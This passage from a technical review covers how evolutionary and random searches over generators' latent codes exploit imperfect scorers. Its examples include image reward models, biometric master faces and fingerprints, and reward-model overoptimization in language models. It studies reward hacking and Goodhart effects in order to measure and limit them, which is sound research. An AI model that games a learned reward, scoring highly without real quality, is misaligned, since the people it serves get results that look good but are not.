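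Wang and Ponce recommend using several generators, although the two they used differ in too many ways to show which differences matter. Tests on artificial units had been a good guide to choosing an optimizer, but they would have been misleading for choosing a generator. Artificial units in every layer they tested responded more strongly to DeePSim's images, while neurons in PIT did not.

Researchers can also optimize images directly, without a generator. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* does this for small regions of the brain and doesn't require the images to look natural. But it scores the images with a model of brain responses rather than live recordings, so the search may again find images that exploit the model's errors.

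### Noise and badly chosen goals

Even when the score is the goal, a single measurement can be misleading. Suppose 40 images each produce 20 spikes on average, with Poisson variation, a standard model of neural noise. The highest of the 40 counts would typically be about 30, although no image is better than the others. Ponce and colleagues' method reduces this problem by showing the ten best images again in the next generation, where a lucky image will probably score lower.

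Xiao and Kreiman added noise of this kind to artificial units, with about 20 spikes for a good image. The search still beat random photographs in four of the five layers tested, but it reliably found images better than all 1.4 million photographs in only two.

Researchers also have to decide which response they want. Wang and Ponce's search maximized the average firing rate from 50 to 200 milliseconds after an image appeared. In PIT, the DeePSim images produced stronger responses between 50 and 90 milliseconds, and the BigGAN images did from 110 milliseconds onward. The averages were equal, but a search that counted only late spikes might have favored whole objects. Similarly, a level designer who asks for more jumps may get them in a level that people don't find harder.

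Even the best image for a well-chosen response doesn't show which of its features matter to the neuron, so Wang and Ponce varied the final BigGAN codes in different directions and measured how the responses changed. After searches that had raised firing strongly, 342 of 660 directions significantly changed the response. In 52% of those, the response peaked within the tested range. In another 12%, it rose steadily toward one end, so BigGAN could still have produced a better image.

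## How is the search done when the generator is a diffusion model?

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps. The starting noise can serve as the latent code, but it usually has far more numbers than a GAN's or VAE's code. Researchers therefore make small changes that keep the noise statistically typical, change the picture partway through the steps, or search a small space built from a few example codes. Tests with scorers not used in the search show real gains but also losses on some qualities, and they provide little evidence that a larger generator is harder to exploit.

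### Noise as a latent code

In training, a network sees real pictures with varying amounts of Gaussian noise added, and learns to predict the noise. To make a new picture, the sampler starts from pure noise and runs the network perhaps 30 to 50 times, removing some of the noise each time. A flow model works similarly, but its network outputs a velocity $u$, which gives the direction and speed at which each number should change:

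$$x_{\text{next}} = x + u(x, t)\,\Delta t$$

A deterministic sampler adds no randomness after the start, so with a fixed caption, the same starting noise $z$ always gives the same picture, and the whole chain of steps acts as a single function $G(z)$. A stochastic sampler adds fresh noise at every step. Ma and colleagues point out that the starting noise and the added noise together still determine the picture, so the search can also include the added noise.

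Stable Diffusion 1.5 denoises a compressed picture of 4 by 64 by 64 numbers, which a VAE decoder then expands to full size. The starting noise is therefore a vector of 16,384 numbers with a typical Euclidean length of 128. Freiberger and colleagues skipped the denoising and searched the decoder's input directly, which may help explain why people saw nothing recognizable in the resulting picture.

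A full covariance matrix for 16,384 numbers has about 134 million distinct entries, and CMA-ES with default settings would need more than 15 million generations to replace 63% of it. Averaging takes codes off the shell here too, because the midpoint between two random codes has a length of only about 91. The search is even harder for video, since HunyuanVideo starts from 4,308,480 numbers.

### Evolving the starting noise

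Jajal, Thiruvathukal and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Evolutionary Algorithms*, tested a genetic algorithm (CoSyNE) and two evolution strategies (SNES and PGPE). The genetic algorithm swaps numbers between two latent codes. If both parents are independent draws from the latent prior, the child is also a draw from that prior, because each number comes from a standard Gaussian regardless of which parent supplies it. This argument doesn't cover parents selected for high scores.

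Mutation adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 0.1, which Jajal and colleagues consider small enough to keep codes near their usual length. But small additions accumulate. If every number mutated in each of 50 generations and selection ignored length, the typical length would grow from 128 to about 157. He and colleagues avoid this in their method, EvoSearch, by shrinking the parent slightly before adding noise:

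$$z_{\text{child}} = \sqrt{1-\beta^2}\; z_{\text{parent}} + \beta\,\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a fresh draw from the prior. The two parts have variances of $1-\beta^2$ and $\beta^2$, which add up to 1. With the paper's setting of $\beta = 0.3$, a child keeps about 95% of the value of each of its parent's coordinates and points about 17 degrees away from the parent.

The evolution strategies sample from a Gaussian, as CMA-ES does. When Jajal and colleagues centered the Gaussian on zero, a few updates moved its samples off the shell and spoiled the images. They fixed this by centering it on one random code and giving it a small initial width.

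They also tried searching for a rotation of one fixed code. A rotation keeps the code's length but, like projection, doesn't exclude codes that are unusual in other ways.

The table gives results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on DrawBench, a set of 200 captions. Each search had 15 steps with 16 candidates. "Neighbor search" repeatedly moves to the best of several nearby codes. The last column comes from separate searches for pictures with small JPEG file sizes.

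| Search | ImageReward, best picture | ImageReward, median picture | Smallest JPEG file (kB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.41 | 0.38 | 66.9 |
| Neighbor search | 1.46 | 0.97 | 53.3 |
| CoSyNE, noise | 1.61 | 1.38 | 39.5 |
| SNES, noise | 1.39 | 0.78 | 71.3 |
| PGPE, noise | 1.26 | 0.92 | 88.3 |
| CoSyNE, rotation | 1.53 | 1.23 | 38.7 |
| SNES, rotation | 1.34 | 0.94 | 57.8 |
| PGPE, rotation | 1.28 | 0.88 | 18.3 |

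The genetic algorithm did best on ImageReward, while neither evolution strategy found a better top picture than random search. The evolution strategies improved with more steps, and after 50 steps their candidates were more varied than the genetic algorithm's, which soon became similar.

PGPE produced tiny files by exploiting a score that did not measure whether a picture matched its caption. The file sizes were correct, but many of the pictures were very simple or nearly a single color, and did not match the caption.

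Jajal and colleagues also report beating a gradient-based method, Direct Noise Optimization (DNO), which scored 0.71 on ImageReward. But DNO worked on one picture at a time, so in 15 steps it tried far fewer pictures than the other methods. The researchers acknowledge that gradient methods reach higher scores when given enough time.

### Changing the picture partway through

A search can also work on partly denoised images. Ma and colleagues' "search over paths" denoises several candidates partway, adds different random noise to each, denoises them a little further than before, and keeps the best. Particle sampling also selects during denoising, copying promising candidates and dropping weak ones. This method depends too much on the initial candidates, according to He and colleagues, because it never goes back to improve them.

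EvoSearch evolves the starting noise first, then the partly denoised images at later stages. At each stage it keeps a few of the best candidates unchanged. To choose the other parents, it repeatedly picks a few candidates at random and takes the best of them. Partly denoised images are no longer Gaussian, so the mutation rule for the starting noise doesn't suit them. EvoSearch instead adds only as much noise to them as a stochastic sampler would at that step. For flow models, it first converts the deterministic sampler into a stochastic one.

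The search saves computation by storing half-finished pictures. If a picture needs 50 steps and the search changes it after step 20, each new version needs only the remaining 30.

*Adaptive Inference-Time Scaling via Early-Step Latent Verification for Image Editing* (2026) notes that most scorers expect clean pictures and become unreliable when a shortened run leaves noise in the picture. Ma and colleagues give the scorer the network's one-step prediction of the clean picture. EvoSearch instead finishes every candidate before scoring it, which takes more computation but avoids errors from the one-step prediction.

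### A small search space built from examples

The seed-code method of Willis and colleagues, called O³, reduces the number of dimensions instead. With $K$ seeds, each new code is

$$z = w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2 + \dots + w_K z_K, \qquad \sum_k w_k^2 = 1, \quad w_k \ge 0$$

Independent random codes are almost perpendicular in high dimensions, so weights of 0.6 and 0.8 keep the length of the weighted sum near 128, while weights of 1 and 1 would raise it to about 181. An older method, REMBO, allows any weights, so it often produces codes of the wrong length. Bodin and colleagues proposed dividing the sum by the length of the weight vector. This corrects the code's length, but weights of (1, 1) and (2, 2) then give the same picture, so an optimizer can waste evaluations on duplicates.

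The allowed weights form a curved surface, and most optimizers expect an ordinary box. O³ therefore searches a box with $K-1$ dimensions and converts each point into weights. With three seeds, the conversion works out as

$$w_1 = u_1, \qquad w_2 = \sqrt{1-u_1^2}\,\sin\tfrac{\pi u_2}{2}, \qquad w_3 = \sqrt{1-u_1^2}\,\cos\tfrac{\pi u_2}{2}$$

where $u_1$ and $u_2$ run from 0 to 1. The point (0.6, 0.5) gives weights of about 0.6, 0.57 and 0.57, whose squares add up to 1. Equal areas of the square map to equal areas of the curved surface, so a uniform sample of the square doesn't favor any mixture of seeds. Restricting the weights to positive values reduces the distortion from flattening the surface, but it also leaves out most combinations of the seeds.

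The seeds can be random codes, the best of a larger random sample, or codes that reproduce known examples, found by running the sampler backward. Willis and colleagues used three pictures of "two astronauts on the moon playing badminton while drinking tea", with ImageReward scores of 1.31, 1.61 and 1.64. The best mixture scored 1.96. They found it on a grid of 256 by 256 points, so the result shows that the space contains a higher-scoring picture, but not how quickly a search would find it.

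For a harder test, they gave the generator only the caption "A vehicle" and used PickScore to score its pictures against a hidden description of a particular vehicle, attribute and setting. PickScore, like ImageReward, predicts people's preferences. A score of 20 usually means a coherent picture that misses the description, and 23 means a picture that matches two of the three details.

The experiments used Bayesian optimization in spaces of 2, 8 and 89 dimensions, with 100 evaluations in the two smaller spaces and 1,000 in the largest. Over ten hidden descriptions, O³ and Bodin and colleagues' combinations clearly beat random sampling, while REMBO did not. O³ did better than the other combinations only in 89 dimensions. Seeds made from pictures that matched one of the details helped, though less in the larger spaces. In very small spaces, random search did nearly as well as Bayesian optimization,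 so most of the benefit there came from the choice of space.

CMA-ES on the raw noise produced only black pictures, but Jajal and colleagues got usable pictures from evolution strategies that started near a random code.

### Two protein tasks

Willis and colleagues then applied O³ to BOLTZ-2, which predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein. The task was to steer the generator toward one of the several stable shapes of the protein calmodulin. The score measured similarity to that known shape on a scale from 0 to 1, so it was hard for the search to exploit.

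With 100 evaluations, including those used to find seeds, O³ reached about 0.68 and random sampling about 0.65, while particle sampling and fine-tuning both did worse than random sampling. Particle sampling was best at 200 evaluations, and at 1,000 particle sampling, O³ and fine-tuning all reached about 0.78. O³ is therefore most useful when few evaluations are available.

The advantage was larger with RFdiffusion, which designs protein backbones. Willis and colleagues asked it for proteins of 600 amino acids, a length at which ordinary samples almost never pass the usual test. The test compares the backbone with the shape that another network, AlphaFold2, predicts for the design, and a smaller error is better. The table gives medians after 200 evaluations.

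| Search | Smallest error | Designs that passed | Distinct groups among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 2.33 | 0 | none |
| CMA-ES with 24 random seeds | 1.19 | 7 | 4 |
| CMA-ES with the best 24 seeds of 100 | 1.08 | 12 | 5.5 |

The last row's budget excludes the 100 evaluations used to choose the seeds, which gives it an unfair advantage. The row above it has no such advantage and still shows a large gain.

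"Passed" here means meeting only half of the usual criterion, which also sets a limit on AlphaFold2's estimate of its own error. The search improved this estimate a lot without aiming for it, but not enough to meet the limit. The improvement isn't independent evidence, because both measures come from AlphaFold2 and a design that exploits the network could do well on both.

### Guidance without gradients

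Some scorers are physics simulators that don't provide gradients. Wei, Ooi and colleagues (2025), in *Evolvable Conditional Diffusion*, derive a way to use them while the sampler runs. At each step, a stochastic sampler draws the next picture from a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. Ordinary guidance shifts the mean in the direction that raises the score $f$:

$$\mu_{\text{new}} = \mu + \alpha\,\Sigma\,\nabla f(x)$$

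The setting $\alpha$ controls the strength. To avoid the gradient of $f$, Wei and colleagues maximize the average score of pictures drawn from this Gaussian. The average changes smoothly with $\mu$ even if the simulator's output jumps. They use the natural gradient, which measures a change in $\mu$ by how much it changes the distribution. For a Gaussian, this multiplies the ordinary gradient by $\Sigma$:

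$$\Sigma\,\nabla_\mu\,\mathbb{E}[f(x)] = \Sigma\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)\,\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x)\,(x-\mu)\big]$$

The two covariance matrices cancel. The sampler can therefore draw $N$ candidates, score them, and shift the mean toward the better ones:

$$\mu_{\text{new}} = \mu + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i\,(x_i-\mu)$$

Each $r_i$ is a rescaled rank, used instead of the raw score so that one extreme score can't dominate. Suppose the mean for one pixel is 0, and four candidates have values of −1.0, −0.2, 0.4 and 1.2, from worst score to best. With ranks rescaled to −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, the average product of rank and value is 0.9, so the mean moves up by $0.9\alpha$. As the Gaussian becomes very narrow, the version with raw scores approaches ordinary gradient guidance.

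The method runs the network only once per step, because all the candidates come from the Gaussian that the network has just produced. The simulator runs once per candidate, so with 100 steps and 50 candidates per step, one design would take 100 network runs and 5,000 simulator runs. EvoSearch runs the network more often than the scorer, because each candidate needs more network runs before it can be scored.

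Wei and colleagues report that their method improved designs for fluid channels and metasurfaces, thin patterned structures that filter electromagnetic waves. But the algorithm scores candidates while they are still noisy, and early in sampling a simulator's result for a noisy channel may be only weakly related to its result for the finished one. The shifts also accumulate, so strong guidance can produce designs unlike anything the generator would normally make.

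### When a different scorer judges the result

Jajal and colleagues judged their pictures with the same scorers they had used in the search, so their ImageReward gains don't show how much the pictures improved. They noticed the JPEG exploit only by looking at the pictures.

Ma and colleagues used different scorers. They expected random search to exploit a scorer fastest because it can choose from the whole latent prior, and they designed their two local searches to reduce this exploitation. In tests on ImageNet classes, the local searches preserved more variety than random search. The table compares how much random search and the two local searches each raised Gemini's grade on DrawBench captions.

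| Scorer used in the search | Random search | Neighbor search | Search over paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic | +1.75 | +1.61 | +1.57 |
| CLIP | +1.86 | +1.19 | +1.16 |
| ImageReward | +2.80 | +1.93 | +2.04 |
| All three | +3.89 | +2.96 | +2.55 |

Random search had the largest gain in every row. When ImageReward guided the search, random search also had the highest ImageReward score, at 1.58 compared with 1.50 and 1.49 for the local searches. The local searches therefore exploited the scorers less only in that they raised the scores less. This test used one picture per caption, so it couldn't reward variety.

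He et al. report that Wan 1.3B, a video generator, beat the ten times larger Wan 14B when the smaller model used EvoSearch and both had the same running time. The models scored −0.15 and −1.24 respectively on VideoReward, which had also guided the search. The larger model ran without search, so this comparison favors the smaller one even if its videos are no better. In a fairer comparison by Ma et al., the small image generator PixArt-Σ received a Gemini grade of 85.62 with search, compared with 84.29 for the larger FLUX without search, and used about 9% as much computation.

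The way a search changes the noise also affects which exploits it finds. *Spectral Evolution Search* (2026) shows DNO raising PickScore over 30 steps by adding unnatural fine-grained noise until the pictures visibly break down. It reports that its own evolutionary method resists this, as measured by other scorers. *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search* (2025) warns that pictures found by search could serve as attacks on a scorer, and suggests using them to train a better one.

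### Does a stronger generator help?

The video tests by He and colleagues provide the closest comparison because they used the same scorer and held-out measures for Wan 1.3B and the 13-billion-parameter HunyuanVideo. The table gives the change compared with videos made without search. "Physics" measures whether objects follow basic laws such as gravity, "long prompts" measures how well a video follows a description of at least 150 words, and the average covers six measures.

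| Search | Generator | Physics | Long prompts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of several random videos | Wan | −8.34 | −3.16 | +0.45 |
| Best of several random videos | HunyuanVideo | −8.48 | −3.27 | −1.72 |
| Particle sampling | Wan | −8.03 | −4.16 | −1.20 |
| Particle sampling | HunyuanVideo | −1.81 | −5.11 | −3.03 |
| EvoSearch | Wan | −6.94 | −1.32 | +2.12 |
| EvoSearch | HunyuanVideo | +5.44 | −1.19 | +1.90 |

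The average was worse for HunyuanVideo with all three methods. When the search picked the best random video, the physics score fell by almost the same amount for both generators. HunyuanVideo did better on physics with the other two methods, but the score for following long prompts got worse in all six cases. As with other held-out scorers, a drop doesn't by itself prove that the search exploited VideoReward.

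This is also a weak test of generator strength. HunyuanVideo is much larger than Wan, but without search its average was only about one point higher. The two also differ in design and training, and none of these studies changed only the generator's quality.

The measurements therefore fit better with the view that exploits now look more convincing than with the view that stronger generators reduce exploitation. Ma and colleagues argue that their searched pictures stay within what the generator normally produces, which fits the small losses they measured on other scorers. A person would easily notice the black pictures from CMA-ES, but could miss that a clean, high-scoring video leaves out part of its description.

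## How much can a scorer be exploited within the generator's normal output?

Staying close to the latent prior limits how much a search can exploit a scorer's errors, but the remaining errors can still ruin a result. Each of EvolGAN's dark Pokémon pictures was the highest-scoring of only 20 ordinary samples, and random search found a face that FaceNet matched to almost a tenth of its test subjects.

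### The exploit gap

Suppose we could measure an object's true quality $T(x)$ on the same scale as its score $S(x)$. The exploit gap is the difference between them:

$$E(x) = S(x) - T(x)$$

A large positive gap means that the scorer overrates the object. Let $R$ be the set of objects that the generator normally makes. Restricting the search to $R$ can't increase the largest possible gap, but it doesn't change the gap for any object in $R$. The restriction excludes the static that fooled AlexNet, but not a realistic fingerprint that happens to match many strangers.

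The gap also limits the damage. Let $\hat{x}$ be the highest-scoring object in $R$ and $x^*$ the one with the highest quality. Since $S(\hat{x})$ is at least $S(x^*)$,

$$T(x^*) - T(\hat{x}) \le E(\hat{x}) - E(x^*)$$

For example, suppose the best game level has a quality of 80 and a score of 78, but the search returns a level with a quality of 60 and a score of 85. The gaps between score and quality are −2 and 25, so the loss in quality could be at most 27, and here it is 20. If the scorer overrated every level by the same amount, there would be no loss.

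Average accuracy is a poor guide to the largest gap. Suppose one ordinary sample in 1,000 is an exploit that outscores every real success. A check of 100 random samples has a 90% chance of missing them all. But a search with 26,400 evaluations, the budget in the master-face comparison, would almost certainly find one.

### Ordinary data, rare data and artifacts

Some of the remaining errors occur even when every fingerprint is real, because any matcher accepts some prints from the wrong person. A better matcher or a stricter threshold reduces these errors, whatever generator the search uses.

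Other errors occur on objects that are realistic but rare in the scorer's training data. Many master faces looked like children or elderly people, whom the recognition systems had seldom seen in training. Such errors hardly affect the scorer's accuracy on a normal test set, so developers can easily overlook them. Developers can fix them by collecting more examples of the rare kind.

A scorer can also err on artifacts, which are features that the generator adds and real objects lack, such as the smudges on generated rolled fingerprints. These errors matter to a designer who wants to use the generated object, and to a security tester if an attacker could present the object to a sensor. They don't matter if the scorer will be used only on real photographs.

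These sources can be hard to tell apart, as with the doubled false match rate of unevolved fingerprints. Bontrager and colleagues suggested that the generators repeat common features too often, in which case each print could be realistic and only the proportions would be wrong. Artifacts could also double the rate. To tell which is responsible, one could look for real prints with the same features and check whether they also match many strangers.

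### Classifier errors inside a generator's range

Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, searched a generator's range, meaning everything it can produce, for pairs of latent codes that give nearly identical pictures but very different classifier outputs. They didn't need to know the right label, because a tiny change in a picture should rarely change the output much. They used gradients, so this isn't LVE, but the errors they found exist regardless of the search method.

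Jalal and colleagues tried this search on a classifier that labels celebrity photographs by gender. Of the pairs they found, 93% counted as nearly identical, and 57% of those received different labels. The average divergence between the classifier's two outputs was 2.47, equivalent to being 94% sure of one label for the first picture and 94% sure of the other for the second. After they retrained the classifier against the search, only 22% of the new pairs received different labels, and the average divergence fell to 0.08, equivalent to 60% confidence in opposite labels.

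Some of these disagreements may not be errors. Many of the pictures had features of both classes, and the two pictures in a pair often differed in a small but relevant way, such as a trace of facial hair. Every classifier has to switch labels somewhere between the two classes. The retrained classifier still gave the two pictures different labels in 22% of the pairs, but with much less confidence, which seems right for ambiguous faces.

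The search also limited how far apart the two pictures could be, but not how far their codes could be from the latent prior. Jalal and colleagues point out that neither picture is guaranteed to resemble a real one. The experiment therefore covers everything the generator can produce, which is more than its normal output.

A test on handwritten digits is tied more closely to real data. It used Defense-GAN, a defense that replaces each incoming picture with the closest one its generator can make, then classifies the replacement. For 97% of 10,000 real test digits, Jalal and colleagues found a generated picture that was within a set distance of the digit and that the defended classifier got wrong. But the limit as written in the paper allows a total change of about 4, compared with 1.5 and 2.5 in its other robustness tests, so some of the digits may have changed visibly.

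### Nine free points and nine generated faces

Shmelkin and colleagues roughly compare what a scorer would accept with what a generator can supply. They sorted the Dlib embeddings of 5,749 people into nine clusters and found that about 91.63% of the people were within the matching threshold of at least one cluster's center. Someone who could submit the nine centers directly, instead of photographs, would therefore match that share of the people.

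Nine evolved faces matched 63.92% on Dlib, 28 percentage points less than the free points did. Across all three systems and every search method Shmelkin and colleagues tried, nine faces matched between about 40% and 64%. They calculated the figure for free points only on Dlib, so the lower results on FaceNet and SphereFace may reflect those systems more than the generator.

Even on Dlib, the 28-point difference is only a rough measure of the generator's protection. The evolutionary search may have missed better faces, which would mean the protection is weaker than the figures suggest. But the clustering method minimizes squared distances instead of maximizing matches, so nine well-chosen points might match more than 91.63%. The search also didn't restrict its latent codes to the prior, so some of the evolved faces may fall outside the generator's normal output.

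Cluster centers have an advantage regardless of the generator. The average squared distance from a center to a member of its cluster is half the average squared distance between two members, so the center is typically about 30% closer to the members than they are to one another. Because a center is an average of many embeddings, it may also be a point that the recognition network never outputs for any picture.

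Shmelkin and colleagues tried to turn the centers into pictures with a network trained to rebuild faces from their embeddings. The network worked well on embeddings of real faces, but Dlib's detector recognized only two of the nine pictures made from the centers as faces. The best of the nine matched about 2% of people, so all nine together could have covered at most about 18%. This is probably due more to the network than to a limit of images in general, because the centers were unlike its training embeddings. In Nazari's most vulnerable setup, images made by adjusting pixels kept most of the embeddings' coverage.

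### Measuring distance from the prior

One way to compare how strongly searches select is to measure the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of each search's returned codes from the latent prior, in nats (natural-logarithm units). If a draw from the prior lands in some region with probability $p$, a search that always returns a code from that region has a KL divergence of at least $\ln(1/p)$ nats.

Suppose a search moves a standard Gaussian by a vector $\mu$ without changing its shape. At a code $z$, the logarithm of the ratio between the new density and the old one is $\mu \cdot z - \tfrac{1}{2}\|\mu\|^2$. Averaging this over the moved Gaussian gives

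$$D_{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\|\mu\|^2$$

A shift of 3 in each of 100 dimensions therefore amounts to 450 nats, which is roughly how far the most distorted fingerprints were from the prior. A shift this large can reach a region that an ordinary draw hits with probability $10^{-195}$.

Picking the best of $n$ ordinary samples costs far less. If a share $u$ of ordinary samples score below a given one, the selection makes that sample $n u^{n-1}$ times as likely as before. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected samples gives

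$$\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The formula gives a distance of about 5.9 nats for 1,000 samples, 2.0 for the 20 Pokémon pictures and 9.2 for the 26,400 evaluations of the face search. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula, which many papers treated as exact, is only an upper limit. If a model has two equally likely outputs, for example, the distance can't exceed 0.69 nats however many samples the search draws. Ties also reduce the distance in LVE. If 1,000 fingerprints all match nobody, they tie, and the one chosen as "best" is zero nats from the prior.

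Beirami and colleagues proved their result for models with finitely many outputs. They credit *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) with extending it to models with continuous outputs, such as diffusion models. The limit also applies to the generated images, because passing codes through a generator can't increase the divergence.

The figures of 450 and 5.9 nats indicate how far each search moves from the prior, not how much it exploits the scorer. Random drift can add many nats without raising the score. For this reason, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) warn against using this distance to compare different optimizers in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

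A normal code length doesn't guarantee a small distance from the prior either. If CMA-ES has narrowed its search in 100 dimensions to a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1 in each dimension, that Gaussian is about 230 nats from the prior even when its codes have the usual length of about 10. Projecting codes to the shell or penalizing unusual lengths therefore doesn't limit how selective the search becomes. However, the best-of-$n$ formula describes the distribution of results over repeated runs, so a fair comparison would pool the results of many CMA-ES runs from different starting points.

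### How much error a given distance allows

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove a limit on how much true quality a search can gain at a given distance from the prior. The same argument applies to the exploit gap. Suppose the gap is normally distributed among ordinary samples, with standard deviation $\sigma$. If a search is $K$ nats from the prior, then for any positive number $t$, the average gap rises by at most

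$$\frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

Choosing $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$ gives the tightest limit, $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The average gap can therefore rise by at most 3.4 standard deviations at 5.9 nats and 30 at 450 nats. A shifted Gaussian would reach the 30-standard-deviation limit if the gap grew linearly in the direction of the shift.

This is the mathematical case for staying close to the prior, but the same kind of limit applies to true quality, so a search that stays close can't find exceptional designs. Improving the scorer avoids this trade-off. Halving $\sigma$ lets the search go four times as far from the prior, in nats, with the same limit on the average gap.

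The formula fails if very large errors are too common, a case known as heavy-tailed error. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that when language models are trained with a penalty on the same distance, such errors can let the score rise without limit while true quality stays no better than the original model's.

Suppose, for example, that one ordinary sample in a million has a gap of 100,000 points. A search that returns such a sample 1% of the time, and an ordinary one otherwise, raises the average score by about 1,000 points but is only about 0.08 nats from the prior. This can't happen when the score has a modest maximum, like the share of people matched or a classifier's confidence. It is a more realistic worry for open-ended scores, such as the measure of oil solubility that very large molecules drive up. Kwa and colleagues also measured several reward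 models, networks trained to predict which answers people prefer, and found errors consistent with light tails. They show that loosening the penalty can still bring large real gains when the error is light-tailed.

### Overoptimization in language models

The most detailed measurements of how true quality changes with distance come from language models. Gao and colleagues used one large reward model, the "gold" model, as the measure of true quality. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimized answers to score highly on the smaller models, and then graded those answers with the gold model.

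True quality rose at first and later fell. With $d$ as the square root of the distance in nats, the best-of-$n$ results fitted

$$\text{gain} = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the curve looks like this:

| Samples | Distance from the model, in nats | True gain |
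|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |

Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data on up to 1,000 samples, then confirmed that it predicted results for up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights, $\ln d$ replaces the last $d$ in the formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a 2024 follow-up, found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits models trained directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

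The best-of-$n$ curve is the closer parallel to LVE within the latent prior, since best-of-$n$ sampling is the same procedure as random search over latent codes. It selects only from answers that the unmodified model wrote, yet true quality still declined when the selection was strong enough. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to features that stop tracking quality in unusual answers. For example, a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher and keep doing so when length no longer helps.

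They also compared answer-writing models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, using the same reward model for both. The larger one wrote better answers from the start and gained less from optimization. But the gap between the small reward model's score and the gold score was almost the same for both, and true quality peaked at nearly the same distance. This is only one pair of models, but it suggests that a better generator doesn't by itself reduce the exploit gap.

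Training the scorer on more data helps, but slowly. Aouad and colleagues treated a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the truth, trained smaller ones on 600 to 300,000 comparisons between answers, and used these to select the best of up to 8,192 answers to new prompts. The highest true gain grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. This quantity rises by only 40% when $M$ grows 500-fold. For the smallest reward model, $\ln M$ fitted almost equally well, so the exact form is uncertain, but growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ fitted much worse.

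Their theory explains the slow growth with a second limit, in which $\ln(1 + 2pM)$ replaces $K$. Here $p$ is the chance that an answer is relevant to a given prompt. With $M = 300,000$ comparisons and $p = 0.001$, the data support about 6.4 nats of search, roughly the best of 1,600 samples. Searching further doesn't improve true quality, because the data don't contain enough information to identify better answers. The number is only an illustration, because the theory assumes that one answer's quality reveals nothing about another's, whereas real scorers learn from similar examples.

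Both experiments used text and treated a model's judgments as the truth. A fingerprint matcher or a molecule classifier may also have a point beyond which more search makes results worse, but these curves don't show where that point would be.

### The best case for the prior

The generator excludes a vast number of worthless objects that score highly, and the ones that remain tend to be easier to understand. A developer can learn little from a picture of static that AlexNet classifies as a starfish. The face pairs from Jalal and colleagues contained recognizable features, such as facial hair and widened eyes, that suggest what the classifier was responding to.

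Errors on realistic objects also matter more, because real inputs could trigger them. Jalal and colleagues formalize this argument. Suppose the generator can copy every real picture to within a distance $\eta$. If two real pictures are $\varepsilon$ apart, their copies are at most $2\eta + \varepsilon$ apart. Making the classifier consistent on all generated pairs that close therefore covers the copies of every such real pair. The guarantee is exact only if the system classifies the copy instead of the original, since the classifier might treat the two differently. It also weakens as the generator gets worse, because a larger $\eta$ forces the classifier to be consistent across pictures that may deserve different labels.

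Errors found in the generator's range helped improve a classifier on real data. Jalal and colleagues started with a digit classifier that already had standard training against small malicious changes and correctly classified 89.93% of real test digits under attack. After about ten rounds that alternated this training with training on pairs from the generator, it reached 96.26%. By contrast, retraining AlexNet on evolved pattern images had mainly taught it to recognize that type of image. Training on generated pictures carries a similar risk. Using too many made the digit classifier fit the generator's artifacts, and its accuracy could then fall to chance.

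Face recognition might benefit in the same way. Terhörst and colleagues suggest studying whether master faces could make recognition systems more robust. Shmelkin and colleagues suggest using them to reduce false matches in general, and mention anecdotal reports that the same real faces keep appearing among a system's false matches. If these reports are right, some of the weaknesses that evolved faces exploit already affect real people.
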